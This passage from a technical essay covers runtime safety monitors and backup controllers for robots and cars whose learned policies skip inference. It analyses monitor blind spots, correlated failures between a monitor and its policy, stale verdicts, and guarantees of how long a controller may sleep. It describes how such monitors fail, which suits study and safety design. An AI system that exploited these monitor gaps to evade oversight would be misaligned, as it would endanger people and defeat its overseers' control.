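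They divided a plant's states into operational states, in which it does its work, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and the hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. New software runs in an application unit, and a trusted safety unit handles that unit's communication with the outside and can take over from it. The safety unit can also have higher priority on the processor, so that a new program cannot delay it by using too much computing time.

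The two controllers may produce different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare the backup to an oxygen mask, which keeps airline passengers alive but does not replace a pressurised cabin. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to today's large models. A delivery robot's backup, for example, only has to stop the robot safely.

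Sha and colleagues also describe a group of three computers in which one is in control and the other two check it. If the controlling computer breaks the rules, it loses that role within twice the longest sampling period in the group. When every computer samples every 20 milliseconds, this limit is 40 milliseconds. If one of them slept and sampled only every 400 milliseconds, the limit would grow to 800 milliseconds.

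The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the system is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system safe from then on. A robot that drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, so it is no longer recoverable when it is half a metre away. A common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. For this robot, a monitor that runs every 10 milliseconds needs an extra margin of 2 centimetres. The monitor needs its own clock because running it only when the policy wakes, every 0.4 seconds, would increase that margin to 80 centimetres.

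Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a monitor for a neural network that balances a pendulum. The network and the monitor share a chip, but separation software gives each its own processor cores and memory. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks whether fresh commands are arriving and computes

xᵀPx

where x contains the pendulum's angles and speeds and P is a matrix fitted in advance. Below 1, the backup can recover the pendulum. At 1 the backup takes over, and it returns control once the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. When a strong push drove the network toward losing the pendulum, the backup brought it upright again.

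Computing this value took at most 0.4 microseconds, while a round trip through the network took up to 3,976 microseconds. A monitor this fast does not need to be skipped. The main danger is that it classifies an unrecoverable state as recoverable. Nesti and colleagues looked for such errors by simulating states on the boundary while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. They found none, but they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. The monitor also has to check only four numbers for a pendulum, and no equally short formula covers a street with children.

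In the original Simplex design, the backup controller kept control permanently once it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back to the main controller, which a robot needs if its monitor intervenes several times a day.

### Waking the model compared with braking at once

The car in the earlier example travels at 50 kilometres an hour, brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and needs 0.5 seconds for inference and 0.2 for actuation. A pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead when the model has 0.4 seconds of sleep left. We assume that a radar detects the pedestrian in 0.05 seconds, the model takes 0.1 seconds to wake, and a backup controller decides in 0.01 seconds.

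| Response | Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, the sleep runs out | 1.10 s | 29.1 m | 41 km/h |
| Radar wakes the model, which then brakes | 0.85 s | 25.6 m | 32 km/h |
| Backup brakes gently until the model answers | 0.26 s | 21.8 m | 18 km/h |
| Backup brakes fully | 0.26 s | 17.4 m | No impact |

Having the radar wake the model saves a quarter of a second, but the car still hits the pedestrian. Only full braking by the backup controller avoids the collision. If the model had less than 0.15 seconds of sleep left, the radar would save no time, because the model would already be awake.

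Direct braking is more disruptive when the alarm is false. By the time the model could cancel it, full braking would have cut the car's speed by 15 kilometres an hour, which may surprise the driver behind. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would have cut it by 6. The backup could reasonably brake fully when the remaining distance leaves no time for inference, and wake the model in all other cases.

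### AEGIS and the age of a safety verdict

Some monitors are slow. A vision-language model can tell a hand from a box, which a distance sensor cannot, but its output is already old when it arrives and keeps aging until the next one. AEGIS, a safety layer for robot arms described in an August 2026 preprint, adds a margin that depends on this age.

AEGIS has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part locates any intruding object with a camera and checks every command against a protected radius around it. The slow part is a small vision-language model that counts the human hands in the image. The radius is

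r = footprint + clearance + v × T + p × M + buffer

Here v is the speed at which the object approaches, T the longest reaction time, p the estimated probability that the object is a person, and M the extra distance a person requires. Between verdicts, p changes with the age a of the last one:

p(a) = p* + (p₀ − p*) × e^(−λa)

The value p starts at p₀ just after the verdict and drifts at a rate λ toward a cautious default, p*. If p passes a threshold, the arm stops.

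On the real arm, M was 48 millimetres, and a confident verdict of "object" set p to about 4%, which added 2 millimetres. If the default is 80% and λ is 1 per second, the added distance grows to 16 millimetres after half a second and 33 millimetres after two seconds. If the verdicts stop coming, the radius widens until the arm stops, so the rule also works as a gradual watchdog.

The designers compared AEGIS with two simpler rules as the arm carried an object past a box. Under the first rule, which treated everything as a person, the arm never moved while the box was there. Under the second, which relied on the latest verdict, the arm delivered its object in all six runs, but in one its tool ended up inside the detected outline of the box. With AEGIS, the arm kept a positive distance from the box in all three runs and delivered the object in two. It failed to deliver in the third because the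 box stood too close to the destination.

Nine runs with the two moving rules are weak evidence. The one intrusion happened after the detector lost the box for four control steps and the arm set off again, so an old verdict was not the only cause. AEGIS also had a fixed 12-millimetre buffer that the other rules lacked. Simulations better separate the effect of the buffer from that of the rule. In one scenario, an object that the monitor had correctly cleared turned into a person before the next verdict. AEGIS was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither rule had a buffer, but the gap closed when both had the same buffer, because a wider radius kept the arm near the hazard for longer.

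The age calculation had an error that would matter for any sleeping controller. It measured age from when the model finished its verdict instead of when the camera took the image, so the evidence was always older than calculated and the radius was slightly too small. The program also counted an unreadable reply as zero hands, which is the wrong default for a safety check.

### NightWatch, a watcher for computer-use agents

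A small monitor can also decide when a slow model should look again. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents NightWatch and tests it on computer-use agents, not robots. These agents operate a desktop or web page by taking a screenshot, reasoning about it for several seconds, clicking and then waiting for a fixed time. The screen can change at any point in this cycle.

NightWatch adds a watcher with 0.8 billion parameters, small for a vision-language model. When the pixels change noticeably, it answers fixed questions such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. Simple threshold rules then choose among three interventions:

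- **Interrupt:** if a dialog, an error or a new page appears while the agent is reasoning, the agent starts again from the current screen.
- **Void:** if the target of a click has moved or vanished, NightWatch discards the click.
- **Wake:** once the screen has settled after an action, the agent looks at once and skips the rest of the fixed wait.

On 100 desktop tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent outside reasoning by 33%, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. The share of time wasted on idling or outdated screens fell from 16.3% to 7.7%. Success stayed about the same, at 68.0% against 66.3%. Total time fell by only 8%, because reasoning takes up most of the time on a task.

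On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Voiding had a clearer effect. The target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions without it and 3.6% with it. Rules based on pixel changes alone succeeded in 30.6% of tasks, less than the 33.3% for a fixed wait, so the watcher's ability to interpret a change seems to matter.

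A robot could use the same three interventions, but they would need to be faster. A check before a click took 0.25 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and the car in the example travels 3.5 metres in that time. Even with NightWatch, 8.3% of desktop actions were out of date when they took effect. A desktop agent can often recover from a wrong click, but a robot may not get a second try. Interrupting also does not make the large model faster, and Su and colleagues found that NightWatch could not help when the screen changed faster than the agent could reason.

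### The dispute over cost

A monitor that runs continuously uses some of the energy that skipping saves. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that always-on filters and extra perception models are poorly suited to robots with limited computing power. It proposes reusing values that the vision-language-action model has already computed. A small probe uses the model's internal state to predict which object the robot will try to grasp, and the model's attention shows which parts of the image drive the action. Checks that need more computation run only if these signals indicate a problem. In simulation, this reduced running time by up to 40% compared with a safe model that did not adapt its checks.

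*VLSA* also supports keeping the filter on. It describes a safety layer that corrects a VLA's actions at every step. The layer improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and task success by 17.25%, so the extra computation can also help the robot complete more tasks.

Much of the disagreement arises because "always-on" can refer to very different monitors. A second vision-language model may need as much computation as the policy it checks. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) measured about 13 microseconds per step for a program that checks the limits and speeds of planned actions. Small robots can run that program continuously, along with a watchdog and a distance check. The argument for adaptive probing is strong only for checks that need a large network.

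Checks that need little computation detect less, however. Gupta tested how well speed violations predicted failure in three simulated policies and found AUROC scores of 0.69, 0.52 and 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. How often the robot's joints reversed direction predicted failure much better, with scores of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.79 for the same policies, but Gupta calculated it over whole episodes, which is too slow for a sudden hazard. Both checks can also miss a policy that moves smoothly and within every limit toward the wrong place.

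### When monitor and policy fail together

A probe inside the policy gets new data only when the policy runs. During a sleep, the policy's internal state stays as it was at the last observation, so the probe can't detect a hazard that has appeared since. Adaptive probing therefore suits depth skipping, where part of the network processes every image. If the whole policy sleeps, a probe can check the decision to go to sleep but cannot wake the policy early.

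The second problem is that the monitor may miss the same hazards as the policy. Suppose the policy misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100,000. If the monitor uses the policy's features and fails on half of the pedestrians that the policy misses, this happens one time in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. Testing the monitor on its own would not reveal this, so engineers have to test it on the cases where the policy fails.

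Shared computation can still carry useful information. An unrelated system, also called *AEGIS*, puts a probe on a weak robot policy and hands control to a stronger one when the probe predicts trouble. It rescued 65 (10.1%) of 646 simulated episodes that the weak policy would have lost, compared with 5.1% when control switched at random moments for the same share of the time. The probe could predict trouble because the weak policy ran continuously, while the stronger policy was idle 62% of the time. But running the stronger policy throughout rescued 31.9%, so the probe missed most of the episodes that the stronger policy could have rescued.

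Probes like these make sense as an additional check on the task. But the component that stops the machine needs its own sensor, clock and power supply, and a path to the brakes that bypasses the policy's computer.

### False alarms and hazards the sensor misses

False alarms reduce the computation saved by skipping inference. If inference takes 0.1 seconds and each sleep lasts 0.4 seconds, the model runs twice a second instead of ten times, a saving of 80%. If false alarms cut the average sleep to 0.1 seconds, the model runs five times a second and the saving falls to 50%.

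False alarms also reduce people's trust. With one false alarm an hour and one real hazard every 1,000 hours, an operator gets about 1,000 false alarms for each real hazard and will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had added its one-second delay for a similar reason. Unneeded interventions can spoil the task too. The probe that rescued 65 episodes also disrupted 10 of the 54 in which the weak policy was succeeding.

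More capable monitors do not remove this problem. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests vision-language models as safety guards on 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, including routine activities that only look alarming. The models missed certain kinds of hazard and made errors when visual cues were misleading.

Every simple sensor has blind spots. A laser scanner at shin height can miss the edge of a table or an outstretched arm. In the robot-arm tests of the August preprint, the hand-counting model output "safe" when a large black equipment box entered the workspace, and only the distance check covered that case. The distance check protected only the tool at the end of the arm, and in some simulated episodes the forearm passed through the protected zone. Engineers need to list these gaps and forbid sleep wherever the sensor cannot cover the likely hazards.

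### Slow interfaces and backups with no safe action left

A fast monitor also needs a control interface that can act on its stop command quickly. On the same robot arm, the distance check took far less time than the control interface, which accepted a new command only after finishing the current one. That wait caused most of the delay before a stop. Shorter commands, or an interface that can cancel a movement, would have helped more than a faster monitor.

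Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change how a machine moves, so that a backup controller designed for the healthy machine no longer works. If worn brakes or a wet road halve the car's deceleration to 3.5 metres per second squared, its braking distance doubles from 13.8 to 27.6 metres, and the monitor will switch to the backup too late unless it uses the longer distance.

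Sometimes no safe action remains. In the example, the car needs 17.4 metres to stop even with the backup, so if the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking reduces the injury but cannot prevent the collision. Only driving more slowly beforehand could have prevented it. Stopping can also be the wrong response, such as when a robot arm has already trapped someone's hand and has to open.

One remedy is to prepare the backup's action in advance, like the exits stored in case permission is withdrawn. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that can return at any time to the most recently computed safe trajectory. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) does not require the backup to be verified before use and relies on runtime checks instead. A controller that sleeps could combine the two approaches by checking, before each sleep, that its stored exit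 will stay usable until the next observation. If it won't, the controller should stay awake and slow the robot or vehicle.

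## Guarantees on how long a controller may skip

A controller can check before a sleep that its stored exit will still work afterwards, but only if it knows how much can change in the meantime. Jankowski called for mathematical limits of this kind on physical robots, and the ETD-MAPPO paper includes a simple one. Control engineers have proved stronger results, mostly for machines in much simpler surroundings than a street.

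### The bound in ETD-MAPPO

Jankowski gives a limit on how wrong a player's value estimate can become during a sleep of N steps:

|V(state after N steps) − V(state at the start)| ≤ C × L^N

V is the expected future reward and C is "a scaling constant relative to the reward magnitude". L is the Lipschitz constant of the environment, which means that two states that differ by d now differ by at most L × d one step later.

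With L = 1.5, L^N is 5.1 after four steps and 25.6 after eight, so doubling the sleep makes the limit five times as large. Jankowski uses this growth to argue for sleeps of three or four steps and to explain why win rates collapsed at five or more. However, the paper gives no value of L or C for any of its games, so the formula can't show that four steps are safe and eight are not. With the same L, the limit after eight steps would be a harmless 0.026 if C were 0.001, but it would already be 5.1 after four steps if C were 1.

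The formula also fails for some values of L. Two cars driving at the same constant speed stay the same distance apart, so L is 1 and the limit stays at C however long the sleep lasts. But each car keeps moving away from where it started. A sound version begins with D, the distance the state moves in the first step, and adds up the steps:

distance moved ≤ D × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1))

For the car, this sum is N × D, as it should be. With L = 1.5, it is 8.1 × D after four steps and 49.3 × D after eight. When L is above 1, the sum grows in proportion to L^N, so Jankowski's formula grows at the right rate in that case.

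Neither version guarantees safety on a street. Limiting the error in expected reward does not limit how close the robot comes to a person. Both versions also cover only changes that follow from the current state and the robot's own action. A child hidden behind a van is not part of the state the controller observed, and when the child runs out, the distance to the nearest obstacle can drop from 100 metres to 10 in one step. Physical contact causes a similar problem. A cup may fall if the gripper just touches it but stay upright if the gripper just misses, so almost identical states can lead to very different ones and L becomes very large.

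### Skipping only where the system can recover

A stronger approach starts with a controller that is already known to be safe and works out when it can be left out. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, did this for linear systems, which follow

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance that never exceeds a known size. (This is a different group from the one that tested the van.) Their method uses three sets of states, each inside the one before:

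- **Safe set:** every state that meets the safety requirement, such as a minimum following distance.
- **Robust invariant set:** the safe states from which the existing controller can keep the system in this same set, whatever disturbance occurs within the limit.
- **Strengthened safe set:** the states from which the system is sure to stay in the robust invariant set for one more step even if the controller does nothing.

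A monitor reads the state at every step. If the state is inside the strengthened set, the gate may skip the controller and apply zero input. Otherwise, the controller must run.

If the state is in the strengthened set, the next state is in the robust invariant set even after a skip. If the state is anywhere else in the robust invariant set, the controller runs and keeps the system there. A system that starts in the robust invariant set therefore never becomes unsafe. This proof doesn't depend on how the gate decides, so the gate can be a neural network, a coin toss or a network under an attacker's influence. To make the system unsafe, an attacker would have to falsify the state reading.

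One example is the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = x + u + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in either direction and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. If the existing controller applies u = −0.5x, the next state from x = 1 is at most 0.6, so the whole safe set is also robust invariant. The strengthened set runs from −0.9 to 0.9, because a disturbance of 0.1 cannot push the state out of the safe set from there.

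If the state starts at 0.55, the controller can skip four times in a row even if every disturbance pushes the state upward. The state would rise to 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. At 0.95 it is outside the strengthened set and the controller must run, because a fifth skip could take the state to 1.05.

If the disturbance suddenly jumps to 0.5, the guarantee no longer holds. Skipping at 0.55 then takes the state to 1.05, which is unsafe, whereas running the controller would have taken it to 0.775. When it runs, this controller can keep the state safe after a jump of 0.5 from anywhere in the safe set. Skipping uses up a margin that is unnecessary under the model's assumptions but also protects against events the model leaves out. The designer could assume disturbances of up to 0.5 from the start, but the strengthened set would then shrink to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the controller could not skip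 at 0.55.

The method reads the state at every step, even when it skips control. In the example, if the disturbances turn out to be zero, the state stays at 0.55 and the monitor can allow skips indefinitely. A controller that did not read the state while skipping would have to assume worst-case disturbances. It could skip (1 − |x|) / 0.1 steps, rounded down, which is eight steps from 0.15, four from 0.55 and one from 0.85. This difference matters for a robot with a large vision model, because estimating the state from camera images may be the computation the designer wants to skip.

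Zero input also differs from holding the last action, which is what ETD-MAPPO does. If the controller applied its correction of −0.275 when the state was 0.55 and then held it, the state would fall below −1 on the sixth step even without a disturbance. A designer who wants to hold actions needs a separate calculation for each action.

### Savings on cruise control

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one in front. The safe gap was 120 to 180 (the paper gives no units), and the front car's speed could vary between 30 and 50. The existing controller was a form of model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. A small network, trained by trial and error, determined when to skip.

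The car skipped the controller on an average of 79.4 of every 100 steps. Running the controller took 0.12 seconds, while the check and the small network together took 0.02, so total computing time fell by about 60%. Fuel use fell by 23.83%, compared with 16.28% under a simple rule that skipped whenever the state was in the strengthened set. The network did better because it learned patterns in the front car's driving, and it saved more fuel when the front car kept to a narrower range of speeds.

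The control step was 0.1, presumably in seconds, so in one of the timings the controller took longer than a full step. The proof assumes that a new input is ready for the next step, so a real car would need a faster computer or a bound on computation time.

The guarantee covers any behaviour of the front car within its assumed speed range. If the front car brakes below a speed of 30, as it would in an emergency stop, the guarantee no longer applies to the car behind.

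### The time until a held command becomes unsafe

Some controllers have to hold a command without computing a new one, for example while waiting for a remote server. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) calculates how long a car can safely do this. It sends camera data to a nearby server and keeps the car's last command until an answer arrives or a deadline passes.

The calculation uses a barrier function, a formula that gives a number for each state and is zero or more when the state is safe. For a car near one obstacle, it is

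h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ) / r̄ − 1/r

Here r is the distance to the obstacle and r̄ is the radius of the zone the car must not enter. The angle ξ is 0° when the car points away from the obstacle and 180° when it points straight at it. The constant σ, between 0 and 1, depends on how sharply the car can turn. When r̄ is 2 metres and σ is 0.4, h reaches zero at 2 metres from the obstacle for a car driving away and at 3.3 metres for a car heading straight at it.

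A second formula limits how quickly h can fall while the command stays the same. The time until unsafe, ν, is the solution of

K × ν × e^(Mν) = h

where K depends on how fast the state is changing now and M on how fast that rate can itself change. The left side is the most that h could fall in time ν, so h cannot reach zero any sooner. The system converts ν into whole control steps, rounds down and subtracts one step, because its estimate of the state is already one step old.

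Suppose K is 1 per second, M is 2 per second and each step lasts 20 milliseconds. A car heading straight at the obstacle can hold its command for seven steps when it is 20 metres away, six at 10 metres, three at 5 metres and one at 4 metres. The deadline shrinks quickly near the obstacle but hardly changes when the car is more than 10 metres away, because h levels off with distance.

Solving the equation at every step would use some energy, so the car can instead read the answer from a small precomputed lookup table. If the expected reply time is longer than the deadline, the car computes on board without sending a request. It also computes on board if it sends a request and gets no reply by the deadline. A filter called a controller shield then corrects any steering command that would make h negative.

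Odema and colleagues tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA, on a 100-metre road with four pedestrians as obstacles. When the car sent a new request as soon as a reply arrived, its networks used 24.3% less energy than with onboard computing. When it waited for the full deadline, even if the reply came early, the networks used 54.6% less. The longer deadlines were around 80 to 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.1 to 1.4 metres. Within 4 metres of an obstacle, the car saved almost no energy because it nearly always computed on board.

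With onboard computing and no shield, the car finished 65.7% of runs without a collision, or 22.9% when the pedestrians' positions varied more. With the shield, it finished every run without a collision. Each setting had 35 runs, so the shielded result is still consistent with a collision rate of up to about 8%.

The proof holds only for one stationary obstacle whose exact distance and direction are known. It also assumes that the car moves as a simplified two-wheeled model predicts, that steering responds instantly, and that the onboard computer can run all the networks within one control step. In the tests, that step was 20 milliseconds and the main network took about 16. Vision-language-action models are too slow to serve as this kind of last-moment fallback.

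### Sensor models that are never skipped

*SEO* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) applies the same deadline to a car with several sensors. The perception models that supply the distance and direction of obstacles to the safety filter run at every step. The others, such as extra object detectors, can skip steps or use a server until the deadline approaches, but must then run in full before it expires.

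With a deadline of four steps, a detector that normally runs at every step can skip three of its four runs, which saves 75%. A detector that normally runs every second step can skip one of its two runs, which saves 50%.

Their headline saving of 89.9% was measured on an empty road, with the work sent to a server. Skipping the detectors on board saved about half as much.

| Obstacles on the road | Average deadline | Energy saved with a server | Energy saved by skipping on board |
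|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 steps | 89.9% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 2.6 steps | 39.5% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 2.5 steps | 43.1% | 22.6% |

These figures cover only the two detectors that could skip, not the models that stayed on. They are also averages over only the runs that ended without a collision, so they do not show how often the car crashed. The safety filter received obstacle positions directly from the simulator, so the tests did not include errors in the always-on sensors, which the guarantee depends on.

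SEO also looks up the deadline only at the start of each interval. If a new obstacle appears during the interval, the filter can correct the steering at the next step, but the other detectors keep skipping until the old deadline. Looking up the deadline at every step would fix this and, with a lookup table, would need very little computation.

### Overriding the interval itself

A learned controller can also choose its own intervals, with a safety check on each choice. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that output both a command and how long to hold it. For a pendulum balanced upright, the interval could be anything from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds in steps of 0.05. Before the command takes effect, a run-time assurance layer predicts the tilt at the end of the interval:

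predicted tilt = tilt + τ × speed + ½ τ² × acceleration

where τ is the chosen interval. If the prediction exceeds 8.6 degrees, the layer replaces the command with that of a standard backup controller and cuts the interval to its minimum.

Suppose the pendulum is tilted by 4 degrees, is falling at 10 degrees per second and would accelerate at 20 degrees per second squared under the chosen command. The predicted tilt after 0.4 seconds is 9.6 degrees, so the backup takes over for 0.05 seconds. If the policy had chosen 0.3 seconds, the predicted tilt would have been 7.9 degrees and the layer would have allowed it.

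The layer checks only the end of the interval. Suppose a pendulum tilted at 8 degrees is falling at 15 degrees per second, but slowing by 75 degrees per second squared. Its tilt reaches 9.5 degrees after 0.2 seconds and returns to 8 degrees after 0.4 seconds, when the interval ends. Checking several points along the interval would detect the larger tilt.

The learned intervals were much longer than those of a classical rule, which picks the longest interval over which a linear model predicts that the system will settle fast enough. The learned intervals averaged 0.385 seconds against 0.202 on the pendulum (1.91 times as long), 0.308 against 0.212 on a cart balancing a pole (1.45 times) and 0.281 against 0.080 on a drone that moves in a vertical plane (3.51 times). These longer intervals came with less steady control. The cart was typically about 23 centimetres from its target under the learned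 policy and 1 centimetre under the classical rule.

The standard controller lost control of all three machines, within 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average, when it ran at a fixed interval equal to the learned policy's average. Haroon and colleagues conclude that adaptive timing is what makes long intervals safe, but their own further test weakens this conclusion. They trained a policy at a fixed interval, with the override still in place, and its intervals were close to the adaptive policy's on the cart (0.320 seconds against 0.317) and the drone (0.278 against 0.290). It failed to sustain long intervals only on the pendulum, where the override intervened on 80.6% of steps. The standard controller may have failed on the cart and drone mainly because its design assumed continuous control.

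The override was useful. Without it, the learned intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter. When the researchers replaced the override with a training penalty, the drone spent about 35% of the time beyond the tilt threshold.

The proof shows that, in a linear approximation near the balance point, a weighted measure of the system's total error does not increase when the backup runs at the minimum interval, provided the motors are not at their limits. It does not show that the tilt stays below the threshold, because one part of the error can grow while the total shrinks. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, although they report zero violations of the threshold "by construction". A separate result for the full nonlinear system requires continuous control and holds only within a radius of 0.009 for the planar drone, which could start 0.3 metres from its target. They consider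 that radius very conservative.

The proof does not hold for a drone that moves in three dimensions. At the minimum interval of 0.04 seconds, the backup is unstable in the linear model, and some errors can grow by 19% at each update. The learned policy still kept the drone hovering with an average interval of 0.302 seconds and never triggered the override, even when the drone's mass changed by 30%. This is good evidence that the policy worked in the tested conditions, but if something unexpected had triggered the override, control would have passed to a backup with no guarantee. A minimum interval below about 0.037 seconds would restore the proof.

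### Event-triggered and self-triggered designs

Event-triggered control, unlike self-triggered control, keeps monitoring the system during a skip. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops both types for neural networks. The cruise-control method is close to event-triggered control because it checks the state at every step. EnergyShield's deadline and the learned intervals are self-triggered. SEO combines a self-triggered deadline with sensors that stay on.

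To be safe, a robot that skips inference needs an upper limit on how long it goes without looking, but theory in this field often concerns the minimum time between updates. In *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the next update as the first moment when a function of the state reaches zero, and they train networks to make the shortest gap between updates as long as possible. A lower limit on that gap keeps the controller from having to update constantly. They also prove stability, which means that a system with a known model returns to its target, but a stable robot could still hit someone on the way.

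### Whether a hidden pedestrian is covered

| Method | What it skips | What stays on | Proven result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened safe set (Huang and colleagues) | The main controller | State reading and a check at every step | The system stays in the safe set, whatever the gate does | Linear model, limited disturbances, known state |
| EnergyShield (Odema and colleagues) | Onboard perception and control while a server computes | A countdown and an onboard fallback | The car stays out of a zone around the obstacle | One stationary obstacle at a known position, simple vehicle model, fast onboard computer |
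| SEO (Odema and colleagues) | Detectors that the safety filter does not use | Critical sensor models, controller and filter | Relies on EnergyShield's result | As for EnergyShield, with critical sensors that are always right |
| Learned intervals (Haroon and colleagues) | Sensing and control until the chosen time | A timer | The backup does not increase a measure of total error | Linear model near a known balance point, motors below their limits |

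None of these proofs covers a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, but the methods would respond differently.

With the strengthened safe set, the pedestrian would have to count as a disturbance, and a gap that shrinks from 150 metres to 10 in one step far exceeds any useful limit on disturbances. The monitor would still call the controller at the next step if the sensor measures the distance to the nearest object of any kind. EnergyShield bases its deadline on the nearest known obstacle, so the car could be holding its command when the pedestrian appears. In the tests, the car would have begun to compute on board within about 100 milliseconds, which limits the harm even though the guarantee no longer applies.

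SEO keeps its critical sensors on, so the filter could respond as soon as they detect the pedestrian. But by then the car may already be too close, and the proof applies only if the car starts from a safe state. The learned policies have no information about their surroundings. A drone that had just chosen its longest interval would keep its command for 0.32 seconds, even if someone were in its way.

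### Assuming the worst about unseen space

A guarantee can cover the pedestrian if the controller treats the space behind the van as occupied until its sensors show otherwise. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a safety filter that does this by predicting the region hidden obstacles could reach. The filter guarantees that the robot avoids any hidden obstacle that stays within that region. The guarantee depends on the prediction, so a cyclist who moves faster than the designer assumed is still a danger.

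A sleep enlarges this region as much as a sensor delay of the same length would. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) computed safety filters for simulated cars whose sensor data arrived late, assuming that a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction every half second. With a longer delay, the pedestrian might already be closer, so the car had to brake earlier. The simulated cars never broke the safety rule.

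The cost in speed follows from a short calculation. Suppose a pedestrian needs a time T to get from behind the van into the car's path. The car is safe if it can always either pass before the pedestrian arrives or stop in time. The hardest case is a car that would just fail to pass, which is a distance v × T away at speed v. If R is its reaction time while awake, s its longest sleep and b its braking rate, it can stop in time if

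v × (R + s) + v² / 2b ≤ v × T

which gives a speed limit of

v ≤ 2b × (T − R − s)

Suppose the pedestrian has 1.5 metres to cover, the car reacts in 0.3 seconds when it is not skipping inference, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Longest sleep | Speed limit if the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h | Speed limit if the pedestrian runs at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 km/h | 12 km/h |
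| 0.1 s | 34 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 29 km/h | 2 km/h |

Every 0.1 seconds of sleep lowers the limit by 5 kilometres an hour. The calculation leaves out pedestrians who walk into the side of the car. A designer who doesn't want to slow the car further can forbid sleep near parked vehicles, but on a street lined with them the car would then save almost nothing.

The assumed pedestrian speed matters even more than the sleep. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out that EU approval tests for automated vehicles use pedestrians moving at 5 kilometres an hour, while even young children can run twice as fast. They developed a speed limit for passing parked vehicles and found that cars would have to slow down greatly even without worst-case assumptions. Even careful human drivers usually do not slow down that much.

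A complete safety guarantee may leave a car unable to move. According to *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), guaranteeing safety with probability one may be impossible, because a car might have to wait until it has seen the whole hidden area, which it can't see without moving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced the driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, rejects the assumption that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Under its rules, cars plan for the worst reasonable case instead, with a limit on how fast they assume a hidden road user is moving. As Graubohm and colleagues read them, even these rules may require a car to drive below 10 kilometres an hour near a hidden area.

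Weaker assumptions delay the vehicle less and still reduce risk. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets a speed limit from the estimated risk of hidden road users. In simulation, cars using this limit took 1.48 times as long to cross an intersection as cars that ignored the risk, but their average collision rate was up to 6.14 times lower. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) has the car slow down before the crest of a hill so that it can stop if a stationary vehicle is hidden just beyond. Slowing early also means the car's safety filter does not have to brake suddenly.

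Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not choose these assumptions alone, because the choice determines how much risk automated cars pose to pedestrians. The same applies to the longest permitted sleep. In the example with a running child, a sleep of 0.2 seconds would require the car to pass the van at no more than 2 kilometres an hour. At any higher speed, safety would depend on no child being there.
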